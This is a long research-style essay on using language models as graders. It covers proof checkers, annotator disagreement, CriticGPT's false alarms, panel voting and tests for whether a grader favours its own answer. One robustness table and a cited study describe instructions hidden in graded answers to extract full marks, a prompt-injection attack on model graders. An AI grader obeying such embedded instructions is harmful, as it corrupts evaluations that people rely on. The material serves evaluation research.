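Gaps cause the most trouble in proofs, because every proof leaves something out. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system in which a model sorts its objections into critical errors and justification gaps. According to the paper, a minor gap may not be well defined, since it could just be a concise argument.

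That system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks in a row. This rule helps avoid wrong proofs but is bad for fair grading, because it can also reject many sound ones. Suppose that a single check wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time. If the checks were independent, the proof would pass all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the system would reject about four sound proofs in ten. Real checks tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the actual rejection rate would be lower, but still at least 10%.

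Shao and colleagues guard against this when they label proofs. They collect many separate analyses of each proof. An analysis that reports a problem counts only if most of the checkers reviewing it confirm the problem. A proof gets a low score only if enough confirmed analyses give it that score. If the evidence is mixed, they discard the proof or send it to a person.

Graders in other systems have both missed real gaps and rejected sound solutions. The checker in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) was wrong in 13 of the 17 cases where it disagreed with GPT-5.4. In 10 of those mistakes, it passed a solution that omitted an important step. In two others, it rejected a valid argument that reused a pattern of reasoning, because the writer had not spelled out the analogy. The critic in *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, rejected one solution at every stage, although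 human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. On almost all the problems, however, the critic stopped incorrect solutions from getting through.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of AI tools for research in economic theory, treats each objection from its checking model as a lead for a person to follow up. Its author reports that false objections include mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality, both of which impose requirements that were never stated. The author also warns that a checker's failure to refute a claim does not prove the claim correct.

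### Asking whether an explanation makes sense

People can disagree about a label because one of them made a mistake or because both labels are reasonable. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in *VARIERR NLI*, using a common language task in which a reader decides whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short text. Four annotators labelled 500 items, choosing one or more labels for each and explaining every choice in one sentence. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

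At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, without the writers' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, not which label was best. A pair passed the self-check if its writer still approved it, and it passed the peer check if at least two of the other three people did. The table also gives the annotators' agreement on labels, where 0 again means chance-level agreement.

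| Pairs counted | Number | Share | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,933 | 100% | 0.35 |
| Passed the self-check | 1,712 | 88.6% | 0.50 |
| Passed the peer check | 1,601 | 82.8% | 0.69 |

Much of the original disagreement came from labels that people later rejected, but some of it remained. After the self-checks, items still averaged 1.5 labels each, so the annotators accepted more than one answer to many items. Some of the rise in agreement was inevitable, however, because the peer check removes labels that only one person would defend.

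In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the statement true and explained only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this explanation. Two annotators chose "undetermined" because the text gives no maximum, and all four approved of their explanations. A fourth explanation supported "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Its writer later rejected it, but two of the other three annotators thought it made sense.

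Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the last label as an error, because they call a label wrong if no writer stands by an explanation for it. The peers' approval suggests this rule is sometimes wrong. A writer may withdraw a defensible answer after seeing a better one, or stand by a bad answer.

The study's question is close to the one a grader of reasons should ask, because people can approve an explanation for a label they would not have chosen. The study doesn't report whether the judges approved such explanations as readily as explanations for their own labels. The researchers could check this, because they know which labels each judge chose.

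They also had GPT-4 estimate the probability that each explanation made sense, then ranked the labels from most to least suspect. Of the 100 most suspect labels, 46 were errors by the researchers' definition, compared with 47 for the best ranking based on peer checks. Over the whole ranking, GPT-4 did worse than the peers, scoring 31.3 against 46.5 on a measure where a random order scores 14.7.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the human writers and checkers with four open models. The models wrote explanations for nearly every possible label of every item, while people had defended an average of 1.76 labels per item. When the models judged their own explanations, they discarded 16.8% on average even with the most lenient of three prompts, compared with 11.4% for people. They were poor at finding the labels that people had withdrawn. The best model scored 26.8 on the same ranking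 measure, and the smaller models were close to random.

Cleaning the human labels with these models helped somewhat. Zuo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict how 100 people would label other texts. Its best score was 0.676 after a model had removed suspect labels, compared with 0.625 with no labels removed and 0.613 with the human-identified errors removed. But removing labels usually made the predicted proportions match those of the 100 people less closely. Matching a crowd's labels is also a different goal from finding bad explanations.

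A model that can write a plausible explanation for any label should probably not be the only judge of whether an explanation makes sense. Showing it the alternatives seems to help. The larger Llama model gave its explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when it scored them one at a time, and 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for an item together.

### Catching more flaws and inventing more

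A grader that raises more objections finds more real flaws and also more imaginary ones. OpenAI saw this trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into answers and describe them, which gave the researchers known flaws to look for. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage of the answer.

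CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring mistakes people preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Longer reviews were more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. The researchers could adjust the number of comments but did not know which setting would be best for training. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's comments invented fewer problems than the model alone and wrote more complete reviews than people alone.

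In one experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, and people then examined the answers in which it claimed to find a problem. They agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. When a second person rated flawless answers without a review, they lowered the rating substantially in 6% of cases. This suggests that the critic found faults people had missed, although most of its objections did not substantially lower the rating.

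By late 2025, OpenAI had decided that a reviewer for working programmers should make fewer and better comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of raising an objection as

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the probability that the objection is correct, *S* is what a correct objection saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. An objection is worth raising if this is above zero, which means that

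*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose that a correct objection saves 10 units, checking any objection takes 1, and a false alarm does 4 units of harm. The reviewer should then speak up if it is more than 5/14 (about 36%) sure that its objection is correct. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm, as it might when an objection can fail an exam candidate, the threshold rises to 11/20, or 55%.

The right threshold therefore depends on how the objection will be used. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker when training a model, but want the opposite in a reviewer that programmers use. The argument for over-sensitivity is weaker when grading reasoning, because false objections may consistently fall on answers the grader disagrees with.

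A grader can catch more errors without raising more false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole code repository and let it run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that graders often do better with the source material. When Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer comments on a proposed change, the programmer changes the code 52.7% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide to the reviewer's accuracy, since programmers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

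Model graders can be too harsh or too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, concludes that they more often lean towards accepting. On one set of mathematics problems, a model grader had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%. But the review also cites a small model that accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Telling both graders to be more lenient would help the second but make the first worse. Requiring evidence for each objection is safer, because it removes unsupported objections without telling the grader to pass more work.

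### When there is no counterexample

Some objections cannot pass the fourth step even when they are reasonable. In the dilemma about the Himalayan expedition, a grader might object that a response gives too little weight to the medical data. The grader can quote the passage, but no fact or rule shows how much weight is enough. The same difficulty arises when a grader finds an essay's opening dull. A grader who doubts a forecast has no counterexample until the outcome is known.

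The grader can often still test part of the objection. A response might say that the team should turn back because altitude sickness always gets worse, a factual claim the grader can check. Or it might rely on a general principle, such as "a leader must turn back whenever any climber has symptoms." The grader can then describe a case where the principle gives an odd result, such as a climber with a mild headache an hour from the end. This kind of counterexample is weaker than a recount of a table, because the writer can accept the odd result or narrow the principle.

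The rest is a judgment about quality, and Nagl suggests that criteria fixed in advance may be unable to capture some qualities of legal writing, such as persuasiveness. The German courts that defer to examiners on such matters still check whether the examiner read the whole answer correctly, applied the same standards to every candidate, and avoided contradictions and irrelevant considerations.

A grader can apply the same checks to an objection about values or taste. The most useful is probably equal treatment. A grader who thinks a response arguing for turning back neglects the medical data should check whether the responses arguing for going on similarly neglect Alex's safety. If the grader penalises only the first kind of neglect, they probably object to the conclusion.

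## Settling disagreement between graders

Graders who test every objection and treat both sides alike can still give the same response different marks. Model graders are usually judged against people, so it helps to know how much careful people usually disagree.

### How far apart people are

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, took 80 answers to one contracts question, five from each of 16 law schools, and had 17 professors grade all of them on a five-point scale. Nagl reports that a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 professors' grades reached 0.96. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in grades that reflects differences between the answers, so about two-fifths of the variation in a single professor's grades came from the grader's severity, taste or luck.

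A standard formula connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.58, the formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for the average of 17 graders and 0.81 for three. It assumes that the graders' errors are independent, and it treats a shared preference as a real difference between the answers. Law grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, according to studies that Nagl cites. If all 17 professors favoured long answers, their average grades would consistently favour long answers too.

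German examiners differ widely too. When 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that runs to 18. The graders had a model solution but no point scheme. Two graders picked at random would differ by much less, about 2 points if the marks for a script roughly follow a bell curve. A point scheme seems to reduce the spread, which on another mock exam was 5.25 points without one and 2.94 with one.

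Random error and personal taste both contribute to disagreement between graders. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) found that the two together caused more than half the variation in the grades that many readers gave the same student papers. A second reading by the same person can reduce random error, but it will mostly repeat that person's taste.

### What a disagreement can mean

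Two graders may disagree because one was careless, the rubric is vague, or the question has two defensible answers. All three can happen with the staff-table question.

| Disagreement | What a check finds | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader passes B (calendar year, 13) and another fails it | A recount gives 14 | A careless grader | Correct the grade |
| One grader gives D (14, no reasons) nothing and another gives it half marks | Both see that D has no reasons, but the rubric sets no mark for a bare answer | A vague rubric | Add the missing rule and regrade every response it affects |
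| One grader passes A (calendar year, 14) and another fails it because the answer is 9 | Both numbers follow from acceptable readings | Two defensible answers | Accept both |

Asking both graders for their reasons often shows why they disagree. If one grader was careless, that grader usually concedes once someone recounts the rows. If the rubric is vague, the graders describe the response in the same way but disagree about what it is worth, and they will probably split the same way on the next response like it. If the question has two good answers, each grader's explanation makes sense for that grader's answer, which is the same check the annotators in the previous section made for labels.

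Having a grader mark the same response again reveals only carelessness. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* ran three model graders three times each on the same Thai bar-exam answers. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost identical marks each time (0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-5.4 Pro was a little less consistent (0.877). A grader this consistent can still apply a questionable reading of the rubric every time.

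In the same study, the three examiners who gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points were following a regulation that allows 0 to 1 point for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for a right conclusion with good reasoning. The regulation has no rule for an answer that reaches the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. On three such answers, the strict examiner gave 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave between 6 and 8. The examiners' agreement on all 15 answers was 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without those three answers, it was 0.73, so a sentence in the regulation about missing citations would probably have helped more than a fourth examiner.

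Dropping the strict examiner would also have raised agreement, from 0.36 to 0.76, but it would have discarded a reading that the regulation permits. Using agreement as the measure of good grading encourages this mistake.

### Why a panel keeps a shared preference

Voting works well against careless errors because it reduces errors that each grader makes less than half the time. If three graders each have an independent 10% chance of miscounting a table, a majority miscounts it only 2.8% of the time. But voting increases errors that each grader makes more than half the time. If each grader has a 70% chance of rejecting response A because the grader's own answer is 9, a majority will reject A 78% of the time.

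Model graders often share preferences. In the Thai study, one of the three examiners graded the three contested answers strictly, but none of the 26 models did so consistently. The researchers place 22 of the models in or near the majority's range of 6 to 8 points and three between the majority's reading and the strict one. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, giving the answers 1, 5.5 and 0.5 points. The models came from many companies and ranged from small to very large, so adding another company's model to a panel may not bring in a missing view.

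The count of 22 uses a generous definition of "near" that includes any model that averaged at least 5. Sixteen models averaged between 6 and 8. Some of the others seem to have treated the reasoning as acceptable but not good. The evidence is also limited, since all three answers respond to one question and only one examiner held the minority view. Still, choosing a model grader by how well it matches the panel's average would make the problem worse, because a model that graded like the strict examiner would rank below one that graded like the majority.

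Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar pattern in human-rights law. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model graders then scored how complete each step of its reasoning was compared with the court's own judgment. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

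These figures make the students look less consistent than they were. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and a statistic that corrects for chance comes out low. On a second criterion, conciseness, the models agreed no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

The students' average is also an unreliable standard for judging the models. If 0.09 is one student's reliability, the formula above gives about 0.23 for the average of three. Even a perfect grader would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Compared with that ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still low. The study is stronger evidence that agreement among models is a poor guide to their agreement with people than that the models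 graded badly.

### Graders that may decline to take a side

Sometimes the right verdict is that the evidence points both ways. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied model graders that check claims against evidence and answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

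The panel, which decided by majority vote, took a side on 18.7% of 150 claims that the dataset labels conflicting. Four newer models, each grading alone, took a side on 21.3% (Mistral Small 4), 29.3% (GPT-5.6 Terra), 30.0% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b). The panel consisted of different models, so this comparison doesn't show that panels do better.

The instructions strongly favoured the "conflicting" verdict. They listed four situations that called for it, told graders not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples, all conflicting. When Xu replaced all this with a short definition of each verdict, the four newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The panel also took a side on 17% of the 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence", so the problem looks like a general reluctance to withhold a verdict.

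Some graders could see the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quoted passage for each. Among claims with conflicting evidence on which the model had taken a side, GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They rarely reported a conflict when the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly (7.5% and 11.6%). The test was unreliable for the other two models, which often missed conflicts they had reported earlier.

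The fresh question points the models to the conflict, so it does not prove that they had noticed it when they gave their verdicts. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of those its list included evidence for the other side. Listing the evidence reduced side-taking in three of the four models, but GPT-5.6 Terra also called more one-sided claims conflicting (20%, up from 9%).

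All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be less reliable than they seem. Two people independently reviewed 20 claims using the same written rubric. One marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from a vague definition of "conflicting".

A grader given the options "uncertain" and "both answers acceptable" may not use them. Asking the grader beforehand what could be said for the other answer helps somewhat, but the evaluator also needs to check that the grader doesn't start finding merit in both answers to every question.

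### Comparing the remedies

Xu applied several decision rules to the same panel's verdicts. The table compares three of them.

| Rule | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct verdict on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any grader says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Majority vote, but withhold a one-sided verdict if average confidence is below 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |

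Majority vote discards useful dissent. In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel wrongly took a side and all three votes were readable, two graders outvoted one who had declined to take a side. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict removes this problem but leads to more wrong verdicts on one-sided claims. In the other 14 cases, the vote was unanimous, so no rule for counting votes could have helped.

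Abstaining when confidence is low has a similar drawback, although a withheld verdict can go to a person, while a wrong "conflicting" verdict stands. Confidence is also hard to use for this, because the panel was nearly as confident when it wrongly took a side (0.90 on average) as when it was right about a one-sided claim (0.93). Nagl reports that abstention can keep a model's agreement with human graders at a chosen level on the answers it does grade, if they resemble those used to set the threshold. That level is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any one candidate is graded correctly.

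Accepting a set of grades suits questions with two defensible answers. Nagl recommends it for validating model graders, citing a study in which graders chosen for matching a single forced label performed up to 31% worse. The set should list the grades the acceptable readings produce. Averaging the 1, 7 and 8 given to the Thai answer produces 5.3, a mark none of the examiners thought right. Each grade in the set also needs an explanation that holds up to scrutiny, or the set will include careless grades.

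A benchmark can report a system's score under each reading, but an exam candidate needs one mark. The fairest solution is for the rubric's owner to choose a reading before grading starts and apply it to everyone. German law requires only that each examiner apply the same standards to every script, and different examiners need not share a scheme. Exam boards often go further by having graders practice on the same scripts, using independent double grading, and including hidden scripts with known scores to detect when a grader has become stricter or more lenient. The Thai researchers held no practice round because it would have removed the disagreement they wanted to measure. Practice makes marks more consistent, but it can also teach graders to abandon a defensible reading, so the board should record which reading it chose and why.

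The remaining option is to pass the case to a person. As with unforeseen routes, that person should form a view before seeing the machine's grade and write down their reasons. This order is good practice, though German law does not require it, since the courts allow a second examiner to see the first grade. After comparing the two grades, the person may change either one, with a reason. Nagl suggests recording each change to the machine's grade as a corrected application of a criterion, a change to the rubric, or a reasoned individual decision. This log would show whether disagreements come mostly from careless graders or from a rubric that needs rewriting.

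Human graders also have their own answers. The strict examiner would have given the contested Thai answer 1 point, while either colleague would have given it 7 or 8. Contested cases therefore need two people who grade independently. If they still disagree and both sets of reasons are sound, the evaluator should keep both grades or ask the rubric's owner to choose an interpretation. Nagl says examiners must reliably catch a model's confident mistakes for this arrangement to work, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

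Disagreement also doesn't reveal a mistake that every grader makes. Nagl would have the system flag any response that contradicts itself or has a grade close to the pass mark, however confident the model is. People should also review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

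## Testing whether a grader favours its own answer

A sample of a grader's verdicts can show how often the grader is wrong, but not whether its own answer causes the errors, because a strict grader and a biased one both reject sound work. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs responses written to be sound or flawed, and needs to know which of them reach the answer the grader would have given.

### Building the test

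The evaluator first has the grader answer each task several times, in separate conversations from the grading. If the grader answered and graded in the same conversation, it might use its own answer as a reference, and the test would create the bias it is meant to detect. Models usually settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, as Xu and colleagues found with database queries, so most graders will have a stable answer to record. The evaluator should leave out tasks on which the grader's answer keeps changing.

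The test needs tasks with at least two defensible answers. On a task with one right answer, a sound response can disagree with the grader only if the grader is wrong, so the test would measure the grader's competence rather than whether it favours its own answer.

The evaluator then writes four responses to each task. For a grader that would answer 9 to the staff-table question, they could be these:

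| | Matches the grader's answer | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Past twelve months, 9 | Calendar year, 14 (response A) |
| Flawed | Calendar year, 9 (response C) | Past twelve months, 14 |

Both flawed responses have the same fault, a number that belongs to the other reading, so neither should be easier to catch. One writer should produce all four responses in the same style and at the same length, because the writer affects how hard the flaws are to find. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o expanded correct answers from public question sets into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each with one planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. When another model planted the errors, graders' accuracy was up to 40 points lower.

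The grader scores each response in a fresh conversation, with its usual instructions and in random order.

### The agreement gap

The evaluator calculates the agreement gap separately for sound and flawed responses:

- gap for sound responses = (sound matching passed ÷ all sound matching) − (sound non-matching passed ÷ all sound non-matching)
- gap for flawed responses = (flawed matching passed ÷ all flawed matching) − (flawed non-matching passed ÷ all flawed non-matching)

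As an illustration, suppose that two graders each score 100 responses of each kind. The numbers passed are invented.

| Grader | Sound, matching | Sound, non-matching | Gap | Flawed, matching | Flawed, non-matching | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 92 | 74 | 18 points | 30 | 12 | 18 points |
| Strict | 74 | 74 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The strict grader is as harsh on every response as the biased grader is on those it disagrees with. This lowers both pass rates equally, so there is no gap between them. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two graders, because each gives the right verdict on 324 of the 400 responses (81%).

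Counting the two kinds of error doesn't reliably separate a strict grader from a biased one either. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measures leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are false acceptances. For the strict grader, that is 24 of 76 errors, or 32%, which correctly indicates strictness. For the biased grader, it is 42 of 76, or 55%, which looks balanced because its leniency with answers it shares roughly cancels out its harshness with the rest. The model grader in *Beyond Case Law* looked strict, but without its own answers we can't tell whether it was equally strict with everything.

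The test needs flawed responses for two reasons. First, they expose a grader that passes everything, which shows no gap between answers it agrees with and answers it disagrees with. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model graders judged whether explanations of why a request had been denied gave the correct reasons. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings did little better than chance at picking out the explanations that an exact check confirmed. Second, flawed responses reveal a grader that checks only the answers it disagrees with. Such a grader might pass 92 of the sound responses it agrees with and 90 of those it disagrees with, but 50 and 12 of the flawed ones. A test with only sound responses would miss most of that bias.

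### How many responses the test needs

With 100 responses in each group, the gap of 18 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap probably lies between 8 and 28. The usual formula for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates (0.92 and 0.74) and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of responses. For the flawed responses, the margin is about 11 points. With only 25 responses in each group, the margin for the sound ones would be about 20 points, and a gap of 18 could be chance. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 400 in each group.

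The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, but each task supplies both a matching and a non-matching response. Comparing them in pairs usually narrows the margin of error. If the grader passed only the matching response on 20 tasks and only the non-matching one on 2, the gap would still be 18 points, but the margin would fall to about 8.5.

A gap can also arise because some responses are harder to check, since 14 joiners may be harder to count than 9. A second grader whose own answer is 14 can test for this. If both graders reject more of the sound responses that answer 14, those responses are probably harder to check. If each grader rejects more of the sound responses that give the other's answer, the graders are probably favouring responses that agree with their own.

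### Changes with a fixed effect on the score

A smaller test changes one response at a time. Nagl proposes deciding in advance how far each change may move the score. This idea, used to test the criteria in the section on rubrics, can also test the grader, starting from response A.

| Change to response A | Example | Permitted effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Three sentences about the company's history | No rise |
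| Paraphrase | "From January to December 2025" instead of "calendar year 2025" | None |
| Another defensible route | The past twelve months, with a count of 9 | None |
| A decisive reason removed | The count disappears and only "14" remains | Loses the credit for that reason |
| An appended instruction | A last line telling the grader to give full marks | None |
| An invented authority | A made-up staffing standard that defines "last year" | No rise |

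The same grader can score the same response differently on two runs, so the evaluator should first grade the unchanged response several times. A change in score counts as a failure only if it is larger than that ordinary variation.

Graders do fail such tests. Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders. Li and colleagues tested padding by having graders choose between a sound answer and a flawed one, then choose again with the flawed one padded to about twice its length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly both times on 84.7% of a set of hard items, and GPT-4o on 20.4%. These figures are lower than they would be on ordinary work, because the set contained only items that at least one of the seven graders had got wrong.

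Removing a reason is probably the most informative change, because a grader that knows the answer can fill the gap without noticing, as graders did with the planted flaws. Li and colleagues built another 139 hard items without using the graders' mistakes to choose them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy on these (76.3%). But on the 30 pairs where the flawed answer left out an important qualification, it chose the complete answer only 36.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The evaluator should remove the count from a matching response as well as from A. If the grader notices the missing count when the answer is 14 but not when it is 9, it is using its own answer to fill the gap.

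Passing these tests shows only that the grader can handle the changes someone thought of. The swapped-reference test is similar, but it changes the reference answer instead of the response.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

A common measure of agreement with people is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes a response.

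Suppose a person reviews the 400 responses in the illustration and, like the biased grader, would have answered 9. The person passes as many in each group as the biased grader does, and the two agree on 380 verdicts. Each passes 52% of the responses, so *p*ₑ is about 0.5, and κ is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.90. A perfect grader, which passes every sound response and no flawed one, agrees with this person on only 324 verdicts. Its κ is 0.62, so anyone choosing a grader by κ would choose the biased one.

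Even when the human labels are right, a high κ can hide errors that mostly go one way. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a model grader agreed with checked labels on 93.0% of 200 responses (κ = 0.86), but 13 of its 14 errors were rejections of correct responses. Correlation can hide even more. Nagl points out that grades can correlate perfectly with human grades even if every one is three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can change who passes.

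*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. It is designed for at least three people who have labelled 50 to 100 of the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

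This is a better question than whether κ is high enough, because it accounts for how much people disagree. But it still uses the other people's grades as the standard. Suppose three people grade response A. Two of them would have answered 9 themselves and reject it, while the third passes it.

| Person left out | Verdicts of the other two | Grader that rejects A | Grader that passes A |
|---|---|---|---|
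| First, who rejected A | One rejection, one pass | Ties | Ties |
| Second, who rejected A | One rejection, one pass | Ties | Ties |
| Third, who passed A | Two rejections | Beats the third person | Ties |

The biased grader does better on the test than the fair one because it beats the only person who graded A correctly. Over many such items, the test would favour graders that share the bias of most of the people.

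*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the model's label and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the model passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues say that a model can pass without being aligned with a smaller group of the labellers. A reader who takes "last year" to mean the calendar year could easily be in that smaller group.

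People and models share some preferences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people also preferred answers that matched their false beliefs. Annotators agreed with each other only 63% and 66% of the time on two datasets that researchers use to validate graders.

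Feng and colleagues test graders without human labels by checking whether a grader's preference stays the same when two answers swap places, and whether its preferences among six answers form a consistent ranking. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. These tests can catch careless grading, but a grader that always prefers 9 over 14 because its own answer was 9 would still pass.

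### Do graders favour their own outputs?

None of these studies ran the whole agreement-gap test. The closest evidence comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of model graders to favour text they wrote themselves. A model's own text usually contains its own answer, so self-preference overlaps with a bias towards that answer.

A model may prefer its own response because that response is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own responses with those of seven others. The stronger models chose their own responses more often, and were mostly right to. On mathematics questions where only one of the two responses was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its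 own. But when its own response was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this error.

The 86% may not reflect self-preference alone, because a model that got a question wrong is also poorly equipped to judge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the grader's own wrong response with another model's wrong response to the same question and measuring how often the grader chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

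The remaining bias differed between models. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's preference for its own wrong responses fell from 35.5% to an excess of 0.3 points over the control. The preference fell from 65.4% to an excess of 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 62.0% to 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models seem to keep more of the bias, though the results for the two larger models each rest on fewer than 60 questions.

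This control removes the effect of authorship, but a grader can still impose its own answer on text it didn't write. If the other model made the same mistake, the grader may choose that response because it agrees with it, and the control would count this as ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses with the same wrong answer as the grader's, and got similar but noisier results. That suggests authorship matters little once the answers match. To measure how much the match itself matters, they would have to directly compare responses that share the grader's mistake with responses that make a different one.

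Rubrics don't remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned the hidden tests of coding problems into yes-or-no criteria, so a program could check whether each response met them. They measured how often a grader marked a criterion as met when the response had failed it, then divided the rate for the grader's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a grader that is equally lenient with all models gets 1.

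GPT-5's ratio on the coding problems was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. A grader this accurate rarely passes other models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate can give a huge ratio, so evaluators should report the two rates as well. Blind spots may also explain part of the ratio. A model that misreads a coding problem writes a program that repeats the misreading, and may then miss the fault when it grades the program. When a model grades reasoning, such blind spots have the same effect as favouritism.

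Other results were less dramatic. On a benchmark of checkable writing instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is consistent with no bias. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own medical answers about 4 points higher than a panel of models did, while Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, panels reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

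Graders can also pass weak reasons without favouring their own answers. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, the graders were too generous with every model's reasons, and leaving out the explanations each grader had written itself barely changed the results.

### Asking the grader why

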